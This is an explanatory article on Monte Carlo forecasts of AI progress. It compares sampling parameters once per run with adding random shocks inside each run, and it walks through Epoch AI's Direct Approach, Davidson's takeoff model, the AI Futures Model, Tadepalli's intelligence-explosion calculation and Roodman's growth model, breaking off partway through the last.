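# Monte Carlo forecasts of AI progress: uncertain parameters and random noise

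## How a simulated forecast of AI progress works, and where its spread comes from

A Monte Carlo forecast comes from running a model many times with random inputs and treating the results as a probability distribution. Physicists developed the method in the 1940s for problems too hard to solve on paper, and named it after the Monte Carlo casino. AI forecasters use it to estimate when milestones such as the full automation of coding will happen. They write equations for how AI capability grows and run them with thousands of different values for the quantities they are unsure of, such as how fast computing power will grow. Then they count how many simulations reach the milestone by each year.

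A trajectory model is a set of equations that turns such inputs into a path of capability over time. A run is one simulated future, from the start date to the end date, and an ensemble is all the runs of one forecast. A parameter is a quantity, such as a growth rate, that the modeller holds fixed throughout a run or sets by a fixed rule. A draw is one set of parameter values picked at random from their distributions.

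A single run with every input at its most likely value would take much less computation, but it has a flaw that Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, described in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month never includes the event, so the history comes out too uneventful. Such a history is unlikely over four years, because the chance of seeing no such event in that time is 0.97 to the power 48, or about 23%.

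### A model with one growth rate

The simplest useful trajectory model divides the distance to a milestone by the rate of progress. The forecaster measures capability in doublings of some metric. A common choice is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose capability grows at 3 doublings a year and the milestone is 12 doublings away. Twelve doublings multiply the starting level by 4,096, which would take a system from one-hour tasks to tasks of about two working years. With no uncertainty, the milestone arrives after 12/3 = 4 years.

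There are two quite different ways to make this model uncertain. One puts all the doubt into the growth rate, and the name "draw-once" will do for it:

1. Draw a growth rate from a bell curve centred on 3 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about 95% of draws fall between 2 and 4.
2. Keep that rate for the whole run. After *t* years, capability has risen by the rate times *t*.
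3. Record the arrival date, which is 12 divided by the rate.
4. Return to step 1 and repeat a few thousand times.

The other, "yearly-shock", leaves the growth rate alone and lets luck into each year:

1. Fix the growth rate at 3 doublings a year in every run.
2. For each year, draw a fresh shock from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 doubling. Add 3 plus the shock to the level at the end of the year before.
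3. Record the first year-end at which the level stands at 12 or more.
4. Start a new run, with new shocks, and repeat a few thousand times.

A draw-once run with a rate of 2.4 passes through 2.4, 4.8, 7.2 and 9.6, then arrives at 12 after exactly five years. A yearly-shock run with shocks of +0.8, −1.3, +0.2, −0.4 and +1.1 passes through 3.8, 5.5, 8.7 and 11.3 to reach 15.4, and also counts as arriving at the end of year five. The bad second year lowers every later value in that run, because each year starts from where the previous one ended and nothing pulls the path back to the trend.

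Plotted together, the draw-once runs form a fan of straight lines from a common starting point. The lines never cross, so a run that is ahead after one year stays ahead. (In a more complex model, the lines curve but stay smooth.) The yearly-shock runs form jagged lines around one central trend and cross often, so a run that is ahead in year one may well be behind in year four. The spread of the draw-once runs grows in proportion to time, while the spread of the yearly-shock runs grows only with the square root of time.

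Forecasters have built models on both plans. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, follows the draw-once plan with eight parameters. They include the share of AI research tasks open to automation in January 2026 (between a quarter and a half) and an exponent for how quickly software improvements get harder to find (0.3 to 1). Kwa starts from triangular distributions, which peak at one value and fall in straight lines to zero on both sides. Once a run has its values, the equations determine the rest of the run. His charts show 40 trajectories, all smooth, and the median run reaches 99% automation of AI research and development in 2032. Kwa describes the parameter values as basically educated guesses.

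### From runs to dates

To turn an ensemble into a forecast, the modeller sorts the arrival dates from earliest to latest. The 10th percentile is the date by which a tenth of the runs have reached the milestone, and the median is the date by which half have. In the draw-once ensemble, the 10th percentile is 3.3 years, the median 4 and the 90th percentile 5.1. The late side is longer because the date is 12 divided by the rate, so a rate of 4 puts the milestone one year before the median, while a rate of 2 puts it two years after.

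If a simulated path rises and falls, the arrival date is when it first reaches the milestone, even if capability later falls below it. Runs that don't reach the milestone before the simulation ends have to be counted as "later than the end date", because dropping them makes the median too early. Charts often show each year's percentiles of capability across runs as a shaded band, which need not match the path of any single run.

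For the toy model, the share of runs that have arrived by each year-end works out as follows.

| End of year | Draw-once | Yearly-shock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 91% |
| 6 | 98% | 99% |

The columns are very close, partly because the chosen standard deviations, 0.5 and 1, give the two ensembles the same spread of capability at year four. Someone who sees only the distribution of dates may therefore be unable to tell which procedure produced it, even though the simulations behind the two columns look nothing alike.

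### Four things a forecaster may not know

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the true value of a parameter, such as the growth rate of the time horizon. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for frontier systems since 2023, based on METR's measurements, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. That is 2.8 doublings a year, give or take about half a doubling. If progress over the period had one steady rate, more and better measurements would narrow the interval.

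People have long disagreed about whether a fixed number, such as a growth rate, can be given a probability distribution. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) trace the disagreement to the two main schools of probability. Frequentists treat a probability as the long-run frequency of an event, while Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief. A frequentist has little use for "a 10% chance that the growth rate is below 2.4", since the growth rate does not vary from trial to trial. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) defends the practice on Bayesian grounds, or as a pragmatic choice, and draw-once forecasts depend on some defence of this kind.

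Process noise is chance variation in progress itself, which the modeller draws afresh at each step within a run. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a loop in which AI does AI research, and in which improvements turn up at random moments, each one speeding the arrival of the next. Their simulated histories climb like staircases. In one illustrative setting each improvement doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average. The smooth version of the equations then has a single "explosion" date, the point at which capability goes to infinity and the model stops meaning anything, after about 17 months. In the random version the average is 19 months, and the middle 90% of histories run from about 10 months to about 32. All of that spread remains with every parameter known exactly. (They are explicit that these numbers are illustrations and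 not forecasts of AI.)

Measurement noise is error in the recorded level of capability. Li and colleagues describe a small example from October 2026, when OpenAI released a repository of 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. A day later, three were removed because of a sign error, so the count fell even though the model had not become worse at mathematics. In the toy model, a shock of −1 lowers every later level by one doubling, whereas an error of −1 in one year's reading lowers only that reading. A chart of past capability mixes shocks and measurement errors, so a jagged chart alone is weak evidence that progress was jagged.

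Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which equations describe the process. For example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rebuilt its forecasting model. The new version, *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. The group attributes much of the change to smaller assumed speedups in AI research before that point. Drawing more samples from the old model would not have produced the new one. Verhagen's *Uncertainty Classification*, an engineering textbook chapter, notes that people sometimes classify model error as epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge) and that no universal classification exists.

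Modellers sometimes turn a structural question into a parameter so that the simulation can sample different answers to it. The AI Futures Model has a setting for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Kwa warns that this setting alone could move the model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Whether to call this 21-year difference parameter uncertainty or structural uncertainty is partly a matter of convention.

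### What more runs can and cannot do

Because an ensemble has a finite number of runs, its percentiles have sampling error. The reported median is typically off by about a month with 100 draw-once runs and about three days with 10,000, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Computers can run small models enough times that this error hardly matters.

Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of what the modeller's assumptions imply, but it does not reduce uncertainty about the inputs. If the true growth rate is 2, the milestone arrives in six years, but an ensemble centred on 3 will have a median of four years whether it contains a thousand runs or a billion.

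Tadepalli's calculation shows that a simulation can have little sampling error and still leave its result very uncertain. He asks whether software progress could set off a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in compute or human researchers. His simulation doesn't model progress over time or forecast a date. It draws six uncertain inputs 200,000 times and checks whether each draw meets the conditions for an explosion. 49% of draws do, with a sampling error of about a tenth of a percentage point. Tadepalli insists that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, only the share of draws from distributions he chose to span the published evidence. Published estimates of one input, the rate at which AI systems come to need less compute for the same work, differ by an order of magnitude. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest such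 progress, 0% meet the conditions, compared with 85% among the fastest fifth. A good measurement of this input would close much of that gap, which more draws cannot do.

### Epistemic and aleatory, and who draws the line

Forecasters borrowed their terms for these two kinds of uncertainty from engineering risk analysis, which estimates how likely a bridge or a reactor is to fail. Uncertainty is *epistemic* (from the Greek for knowledge) when it comes from not knowing something, and *aleatory* (from the Latin for dice) when it comes from chance in the thing itself. Parameter uncertainty is epistemic, and modellers usually treat process noise as aleatory. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) states the standard view that more data can improve the estimate of a random quantity's distribution but not reduce its variability. With a century of data, the toy modeller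 would learn that the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 1, but she still couldn't predict next year's shock.

Most practical problems contain both kinds of uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building, where the gusts are random and the engineer's statistics for them come from limited records and may be wrong. One method they describe is a two-layer model, with epistemic uncertainty in the outer layer and aleatory uncertainty in the inner one. In a toy version, the modeller draws a growth rate, simulates a few hundred histories with that rate and different shocks, then repeats the process with another rate. Keeping the layers separate lets the modeller see how much outcomes vary by chance alone at each rate, which can't be seen in a single pooled histogram.

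Some theorists doubt that there are two kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies, reviewing a report on earthquake hazard, quote its concession that leading thinkers on probability recognise only one. For a single event, the distinction may also make no difference to the probability. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) gives the example of a coin that may or may not be fair. Someone who cares only about the next toss can combine their doubt about the coin and the randomness of the toss into one probability. The history of AI will also happen only once, so a forecaster who wants only the probability of reaching a milestone by 2030 can combine the two kinds of uncertainty in the same way.

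*Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) is still engineers' standard reference on the difference between chance (aleatory uncertainty) and missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its argument that the line between the two is clear only inside a given model. For example, an observer who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance, so for that observer much of what is usually treated as randomness would count as missing knowledge. The same source of uncertainty may be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another, depending on what the modeller chooses to include.

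A modeller can also replace some of the yearly random shocks to AI progress with known causes. Suppose that one year brings 5 doublings instead of 3 because a giant data centre opened that January. In the toy model, this is a random shock of +2. Kwa's model has compute as an input that changes over time, so a modeller could enter the new data centre there and the equations would produce extra progress without a random shock. The opening date would still be uncertain, but this uncertainty would be epistemic, and a look at the construction site could reduce it. As the modeller adds more causes, the shocks shrink and the list of uncertain parameters grows. It seems unlikely that anyone could identify every cause of something like the timing of a research breakthrough, so in practice some process noise remains.

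The size of the noise also depends on the modeller's choices. In Li and colleagues' intelligence-explosion model, the modeller decides what counts as one "idea". For the same feedback strength and initial rate of progress, their formula gives the explosion date a standard deviation of about 37% of its mean if each idea doubles capability, but about 10% if each idea adds 5%.

The labels can still be useful. According to a reactor safety report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), some analysts consider the ambiguity unimportant if it doesn't change the conclusions relevant to a decision. Whether an AI forecast passes this test depends on what the forecaster wants from it. The choice of procedure barely affects the dates in the table above, but it matters a good deal once a year has gone by. If the first year brings 3.5 doublings, the draw-once model implies 3.5 doublings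 every year and arrival at 3.4 years. In the yearly-shock model, the extra half doubling was luck, so the remaining 8.5 doublings should come at 3 a year, and the expected path crosses the line at about 3.8 years.

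## The case for sampling parameters and leaving each run deterministic

Several of the best-known simulations of AI progress follow the draw-once plan. The main argument for it is that an error in the growth rate adds to the forecast's error every year. Suppose the true rate in the toy model is 3.5 doublings a year and the forecaster uses 3. Her forecast is half a doubling too low after one year and five doublings too low after ten, which is a factor of 32. The yearly shocks, with their standard deviation of one doubling, are typically larger than half a doubling in any single year, but they partly cancel out over time. After ten years they typically add up to about 3.2 doublings, a factor of nine.

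The shocks cancel this much only if they are independent. If one bad year makes another more likely, they cancel less, and a slump that lasts the whole decade can throw the forecast off as much as a wrong growth rate. A defender of sampling parameters once per run could answer that uncertainty about a decade-long slump is uncertainty about the growth rate, so the forecaster should widen the distribution for the rate to cover it.

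Draw-once models are also easy to inspect. Their assumptions are listed as parameters, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and run the model again. The AI Futures Project put its model on an interactive website for this purpose. The values can still be wrong, and the group concedes that only some of them rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One early reader complained that the model had so many parameters that using it meant trusting whoever had estimated them.

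Tracing an outcome to its causes is the benefit that depends most on keeping chance out of the runs. If two deterministic runs differ in one input, that input explains the whole difference between their outcomes. The same early reader found a puzzling result in the AI Futures Model. The model uses its parameter for superexponential growth only to calculate when AI will automate coding. Yet raising that parameter from 0.90 to 1.00, which makes growth exponential instead of superexponential, also lengthened the time between automated coding and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four.

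One of the developers suspected that the parameter affected the time from automated coding to superintelligence only by changing when automated coding arrived, because compute grows more slowly in the model's later years. He tested this by delaying automated coding in two ways. It arrived in January 2040 with the parameter at 0.99, and in December 2039 with a longer initial doubling time instead. Superintelligence followed four years and two months later in both runs, as he expected. He later noted that the parameter also acts through another, probably smaller, channel. If each run had contained its own random shocks, he would have needed to average many runs at each setting, or use the same shocks in both, before he could trust the comparison.

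### How an estimate becomes a distribution

A Monte Carlo forecast needs a probability distribution for every uncertain parameter, but the modeller usually starts with only a best guess and a range, taken from data or from asking people. One example is a 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The model is based on what Epoch calls the Direct Approach.

The Direct Approach estimates how much compute would be needed to train a transformative AI, meaning one whose effects would rival those of the industrial revolution. The method uses a hypothetical judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether an AI or a human expert wrote it. The better the AI, the more text the judge needs. If the judge needs more text than a scientific paper contains, the AI can produce papers that pass for an expert's. Scaling laws, formulas that predict an AI model's error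 from its size and amount of training data, imply how much text an ideal judge would need at each level of training compute. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge, and the "slowdown factor" is how many times more. With a higher factor, a weaker AI can pass, so the estimated compute requirement is lower.

There is no reliable data on how quickly trained people can tell the two apart, and Epoch AI describes the slowdown factor as perhaps its most subjective parameter. Guided by an internal poll, it chose a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Getting from these three numbers to thousands of draws takes a few steps:

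1. Take natural logarithms, which gives 2.29, 3.97 and 5.67. The middle value lies almost exactly halfway between the others, so a bell curve fits the logarithms well. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a lognormal distribution.
2. Find the standard deviation of the logarithm. The 85th percentile of a bell curve is 1.04 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation here is about 1.63.
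3. For each run, draw a number *z* from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set the slowdown factor to 53.1 × e^(1.63*z*). If *z* is −1, the factor is about 10. If *z* is 1, it is about 271.

Lognormals suit quantities that can't be negative and that people know only to within some multiple. The curve also determines values that the three percentiles don't specify. The mean of the draws is about 200, nearly four times the median, because a few draws are enormous. One draw in 40 is above roughly 1,300. About 0.7% of draws fall below 1, which would make human judges better than ideal ones, so a careful modeller would cut off the curve below 1.

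Epoch AI treats its other inputs in much the same way, basing some distributions on historical data and others on polls. Each run draws every value once and then applies fixed yearly equations. In the published specification, which the group later revised, spending on the largest training run grows at a rate with a mean of 62.7% a year and a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points. Because growth compounds, a run that draws 85% multiplies spending by about 470 in ten years, while one that draws 40% multiplies it by about 30, as long as spending stays below a ceiling tied to the size of the world economy.

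For each year, a run multiplies the money spent by the computation a dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms. Transformative AI counts as achievable from the first year the product exceeds the requirement. That happened by 2030 in 57% of runs, by 2050 in 85% and by 2100 in 91%. The median year was 2029 and the 10th percentile was 2025, so some of these runs have already turned out wrong.

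### The Full Takeoff Model

The Direct Approach model extrapolates progress in algorithms and hardware from past trends. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, adds a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that improves AI. Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can enter their own parameters.

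Davidson estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. As in the toy model, he divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how many times more "effective compute" (physical computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) it takes to train the more capable AI. His best guess is 10,000 times more, and he considers anything from about 10 to 100 million times plausible. With every parameter at its best guess, the transition takes about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about five if it does some.

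To run a Monte Carlo analysis, he gave each parameter a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half the distribution is log-uniform, so a draw between 10 and 20 is as likely as one between 20 and 40. Unlike with a lognormal, no draw can fall outside the range. The one exception is the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, for which he used a distribution from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast that compares AI training with the human brain.

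Some combinations of sampled values imply that AI is already far more capable than it is. If a run draws a low compute requirement for full automation and a very large distance between 20% and 100% automation, the 20% level falls below the compute companies had already used to train models, and AI should already be doing a large share of the world's work. Davidson redrew the other parameters whenever a combination implied that existing AI could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. This lowered the median distance from 10,000 times to about 2,000 times.

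The median crossing time was therefore 2.9 years in the ensemble, compared with about five years in the best-guess run. Part of the difference comes from the smaller distance, and the rest comes from draws in which AI research is easier to automate than other work, so that AI has already sped up its own development by the time the crossing begins. The best-guess run is a poor guide to the middle of the ensemble, even though both use the same equations and judgements.

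Full economic automation came before 2100 in 89% of the 10,000 runs. The median date was 2043 and the 10th percentile was 2029. The published results class 74% of runs as slow takeoffs, but among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, half went from 20% to 100% in 2.9 years or less, and a tenth did so in under ten months.

Because nothing random happens within a run, Davidson can identify what produces the fast takeoffs. Takeoffs of less than a year mostly occur when either the distance to full automation is short and many existing chips can be moved onto the largest training run, or AI has already automated much of AI research when the takeoff begins. He can also measure the effect of changing one input. When he replaced the distribution for training requirements with one whose median was 100,000 times lower, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

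He then ranked the parameters by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Training requirements ranked first, the distance second, and the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel third. Epoch AI describes this as a superficial sensitivity analysis. It measures each parameter's effect only with the others held at one set of values, so it can miss a parameter that matters a great deal in another part of the ensemble.

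The model's forecast dates soon became outdated. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated inputs the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A forecaster could make this correction without changing the equations, which is an advantage of keeping the assumptions in a list of inputs. The correction also shows that the original ranges gave little protection against a few inputs being wrong in the same direction.

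### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released a model in December 2025 that uses the same equations for three stages of AI progress. In the first stage, AI takes over coding, ending with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers, until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives during this third stage unless progress stalls first.

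In outline, the model repeats the following loop:

1. Multiply training compute by the efficiency of current software to get effective compute.
2. Use effective compute to set the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and how good its research taste is.
3. Combine human and AI coding labour with the compute available for experiments to get the pace of experiments. A shortage of either one holds back the pace.
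4. Multiply the pace of experiments by research taste to get research effort.
5. Let research effort raise software efficiency, with each gain harder to find than the one before, and return to step 1.

METR's time horizon enters at only one point. The group extrapolates the trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder will require.

None of these steps contains a random term. The published model is a set of differential equations that a computer solves forward in time, so the spread of outcomes comes entirely from the parameter draws. One of the model's authors has wondered about a different design, in which a new approach to AI has some chance each year of changing the slope of the trend, which would add process noise to each run. He also points out that if a sudden jump is coming at an unknown time, the probability that it has already happened rises fairly smoothly from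 year to year. An ensemble of smooth curves with uncertain parameters can approximate this probability, although no single run will contain a jump.

The sampled parameters include the current doubling time of the time horizon, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. Some ranges are extremely wide. The 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times. With the values Eli Lifland chose, the median date for the Automated Coder is late 2030 and the 90th percentile is 2062. Superintelligence follows within one year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%.

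Whether the last stage accelerates depends mostly on two parameters. Let *m* be the number of doublings in research taste that come with each doubling of effective compute, and let *β* measure how quickly software improvements get harder to find. To see what taste can do alone, hold compute fixed and leave out further gains from coding. The growth rate of software efficiency *S* is then proportional to *S* raised to the power *m* − *β*. Research taste doubles once software efficiency has gone through 1/*m* doublings. Over that stretch the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^((*m* − *β*)/*m*), and so the next doubling of taste takes

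*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

times as long as the last one. If *m* is larger than *β*, then *b* is below 1 and the doublings keep getting faster. With Lifland's median values, *β* is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, so *b* is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

The run with median parameters therefore slows down when taste is the only thing improving. The ensemble is much more divided. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of runs, and in 17% *b* is below 0.7, which makes them at least as aggressive as the group's older AI 2027 model. (Takeoff in the full model is faster than *b* alone suggests, because compute keeps growing and coding automation still helps a little.)

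The group also looked at the runs in which a superhuman coder, a more demanding version of the Automated Coder, arrives in 2027. Of these runs, 35% are more aggressive than the AI 2027 model, compared with 17% of the whole ensemble. Sorting the runs this way helps show how worried people should be about what follows if coding automation comes early. Some of the link comes from the equations, since certain parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after the milestone. But the modellers also specified that runs with fast growth in coding ability should tend to have fast growth in research taste, so part of the rise reflects their own judgement. One modeller is unsure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. He reasons that if the milestone comes late, a vast amount of compute will have accumulated by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

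### Six inputs and two conditions

Tadepalli's simulation, in which 49% of draws produce a software intelligence explosion, uses a much smaller model. In the model, AI research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can do. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, while if only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks and supplies no extra labour in total.

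Tadepalli turns this into two ratios, and an explosion happens if both are above 1. The efficiency ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, which he measures by staff numbers at AI companies. It gives the number of doublings in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Above 1, each round of progress more than pays for the next. The capability ratio applies the same test to the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research:

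capability ratio = (*k* × *s* × horizon growth) / ((1 − *σ*) × research input growth)

Here *s* is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more compute. The task-length index *k* describes how research work divides between short and long tasks. At his central value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still do. The last input, *σ*, measures how easily progress on one research task makes up for a lack of it on another. At zero there is no substitution, and the task with the least progress limits research as a whole.

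The table gives all six inputs. Growth rates are in natural-log units per year, so 0.69 means doubling every year. The last column is the Sobol index, which measures how much each input matters.

| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | lognormal | 0.45 |
| Research input growth | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform | 0.11 |
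| Task-length index *k* | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform | 0.02 |
| Substitution *σ* | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform | 0.02 |
| Software share *s* | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | lognormal | 0.00 |

The evidence behind the rows varies widely in quality. METR's measurements give a fairly narrow interval for the growth of the time horizon. The central value of *k* is based on the 15 tasks in METR's suite that took people more than four hours and have measured completion times. Using a one-hour cutoff instead lowers *k* from 1.31 to 0.52. Nobody has estimated *σ* for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of the wider economy.

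At the central values, the efficiency ratio is 1.07 and the capability ratio is 3.45. Across 200,000 independent draws, the median efficiency ratio is also 1.07, but the median capability ratio is only 2.01. Most of this drop comes from the distributions for *k* and *σ*, whose medians (about 0.99 and 0.42) differ from the central values. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws, which Tadepalli considers a more robust finding than the 49%.

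### What a Sobol index measures

Varying one parameter at a time, as Davidson did, shows how far it can move a result from one starting point. A Sobol index averages over the whole ensemble instead. It is the expected share of an output's variance that would disappear if someone learned the exact value of one input and nothing else. For an input *x* and an outcome *Y*, the formula is

*S* = 1 − E(Var[*Y* | *x*]) / Var(*Y*)

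In Tadepalli's case, *Y* is 1 if a draw produces an explosion and 0 if it doesn't. An outcome with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the initial variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. If a perfect measurement put efficiency growth in the slowest fifth of draws, an explosion would be practically ruled out and the variance would drop to zero. In the fastest fifth, where 85% of draws explode, the variance would be 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. In the middle it would stay closer to 0.25. On average across the possible growth rates, 55% of the original variance remains, so the index is 0.45.

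Tadepalli estimates the indices by running the model in pairs. The two runs in each pair use the same value for one input and draw the others separately. The more closely their outcomes agree, beyond what chance would produce, the higher the index of the shared input. The model has no randomness of its own, so two runs that shared all six values would always have the same outcome, and the six inputs therefore account for all of the variance.

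The indices in the table add up to only about 0.61 because the inputs also interact. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove 24% of the variance, more than the 16% their separate indices add up to. Learning efficiency growth alone would remove 45%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs, so reducing it requires information about both. For example, an efficiency growth rate of 0.9 passes the test if research input grows at 0.7 and fails if it grows at 1.1.

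This is probably the most useful output of a draw-once ensemble for someone deciding what to measure next. It suggests that better data on efficiency would be far more useful than a more precise estimate of the time-horizon trend, despite the attention the trend gets. A low index is easy to misread, however. Time-horizon growth scores 0.00 partly because its range is narrow and partly because the capability condition is usually met by a wide margin. It would matter more in a model that used it to set a date.

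The index is also only as reliable as the ranges. Tadepalli combines four published estimates of efficiency growth (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09). He averages the estimates to set the centre of his distribution and averages their error margins to set its width. The width therefore ignores how much the estimates disagree, and the lowest one falls far outside the resulting range of 0.42 to 2.02. By a rough calculation, if he drew from the four estimates separately with the same weights, a little over half of draws would still pass the efficiency test, but about a sixth of all draws would fail by a very wide margin.

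### What independent draws assume

Tadepalli draws his six inputs independently, so a high value for one makes a high value for another neither more nor less likely. His reason is that the inputs come from unrelated data sources. Assuming independence can have a large effect on the extremes of a forecast, as a simple product of two factors shows.

Suppose better chips and better algorithms will each multiply effective compute by 10 over some period, give or take. Each factor is lognormal with a median of 10, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, so 80% of draws fall between about 5 and 19. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the two logarithms. If the correlation between them is *ρ*, its variance is

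0.5² + 0.5² + 2 × *ρ* × 0.5 × 0.5

The median of the product is 100 whatever the correlation. The rest of the distribution changes as follows.

| Correlation | Middle 80% of draws | Chance of more than 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 247 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 33 to 303 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 28 to 360 | 8.3% |

When parameters are drawn independently, a high value for one often coincides with a low value for another, and the two partly cancel. Independent yearly shocks matter less over a decade for the same reason. The main argument for sampling parameters is that their errors don't cancel over time, but drawing a long list of them independently brings back some cancelling between parameters. If the factors have a common cause, such as a wave of investment that speeds up both chips and algorithms, the ensemble's range of outcomes will be too narrow.

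Davidson avoided this by building in correlations. The strongest are between growth in AI investment in different areas, because he expects that if spending on software research rises quickly, spending on hardware research will too. He gave training requirements a medium correlation with the distance between 20% and 100% automation, and also with investment growth, because spending can grow faster from a low base. He later thought that he had set the correlations too high and so made the extreme outcomes more extreme, although the hard limits of his ranges have the opposite effect. Modellers rarely have data for estimating the correlation between two guesses, but leaving it out is equivalent to setting it to zero.

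In a ratio, such as Tadepalli's efficiency ratio, positive correlation has the opposite effect and narrows the result. In his model, research effort drives efficiency, so someone who learned that research input had grown unusually fast might reasonably expect efficiency to have grown faster too. A correlation of 0.5 between the two would shrink the standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm by about a fifth. The share of draws above 1 would hardly change, because the median is so close to 1.

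His 49% doesn't depend much on the independence assumption for another reason. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. As long as those two figures stand, both conditions must hold in between 41% and 56% of draws, however the two ratios are correlated. The lower limit is 41% because 44% of draws fail on efficiency and 15% on capability, so at most 59% fail on either. A forecast of dates that multiplies a dozen uncertain factors has no such limits, and its 10th and 90th percentiles can depend heavily on correlations that the modeller had to guess.

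## The case for putting randomness inside each run

A draw-once run sets all its random values at the start. Real progress also depends on chance events along the way, such as a method working better than expected or a chip factory opening a year late. The case for simulating these events is strongest where progress speeds up further progress, because the effects of early luck then compound.

A small change to the toy model shows the effect. Suppose capability grows by 2 doublings in the first year, and each doubling already gained adds a quarter of a doubling to yearly growth. Without shocks, capability reaches 2, 4.5, 7.6 and 11.5 doublings at the end of the first four years. One extra doubling from luck in year one raises those levels to 3, 5.8, 9.2 and 13.5, so the run ends year four nearly two doublings ahead. The same luck in year four would put it only one doubling ahead. Without the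 feedback, an extra doubling in any of the four years would leave the run exactly one doubling ahead at the end.

### Twelve thousand years of random growth

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applies this idea to economic history. Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether the long acceleration of economic growth could continue, and he considers AI the most plausible way it could. He measures the economy by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, his series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

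The equation appears in his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020):

d*Y* = (*sY*^(1+*B*) + *δY*) d*t* + *σ*√(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

Here *Y* is GWP in billions of dollars, and d*Y* is its change over a very short time d*t*. The other terms work as follows.

- *sY*^(1+*B*) is growth from reinvestment, as societies put part of their output into people, tools and ideas that produce more. The parameter *s* sets its strength. *B* is the scale effect, which determines how much faster a larger economy grows in percentage terms. At *B* = 0, growth is exponential. At Roodman's estimate of 0.55, an economy ten times larger grows about 3.6 times faster.
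- *δY* is a gain or loss at a constant percentage rate. The estimate is slightly negative, so it represents depreciation.
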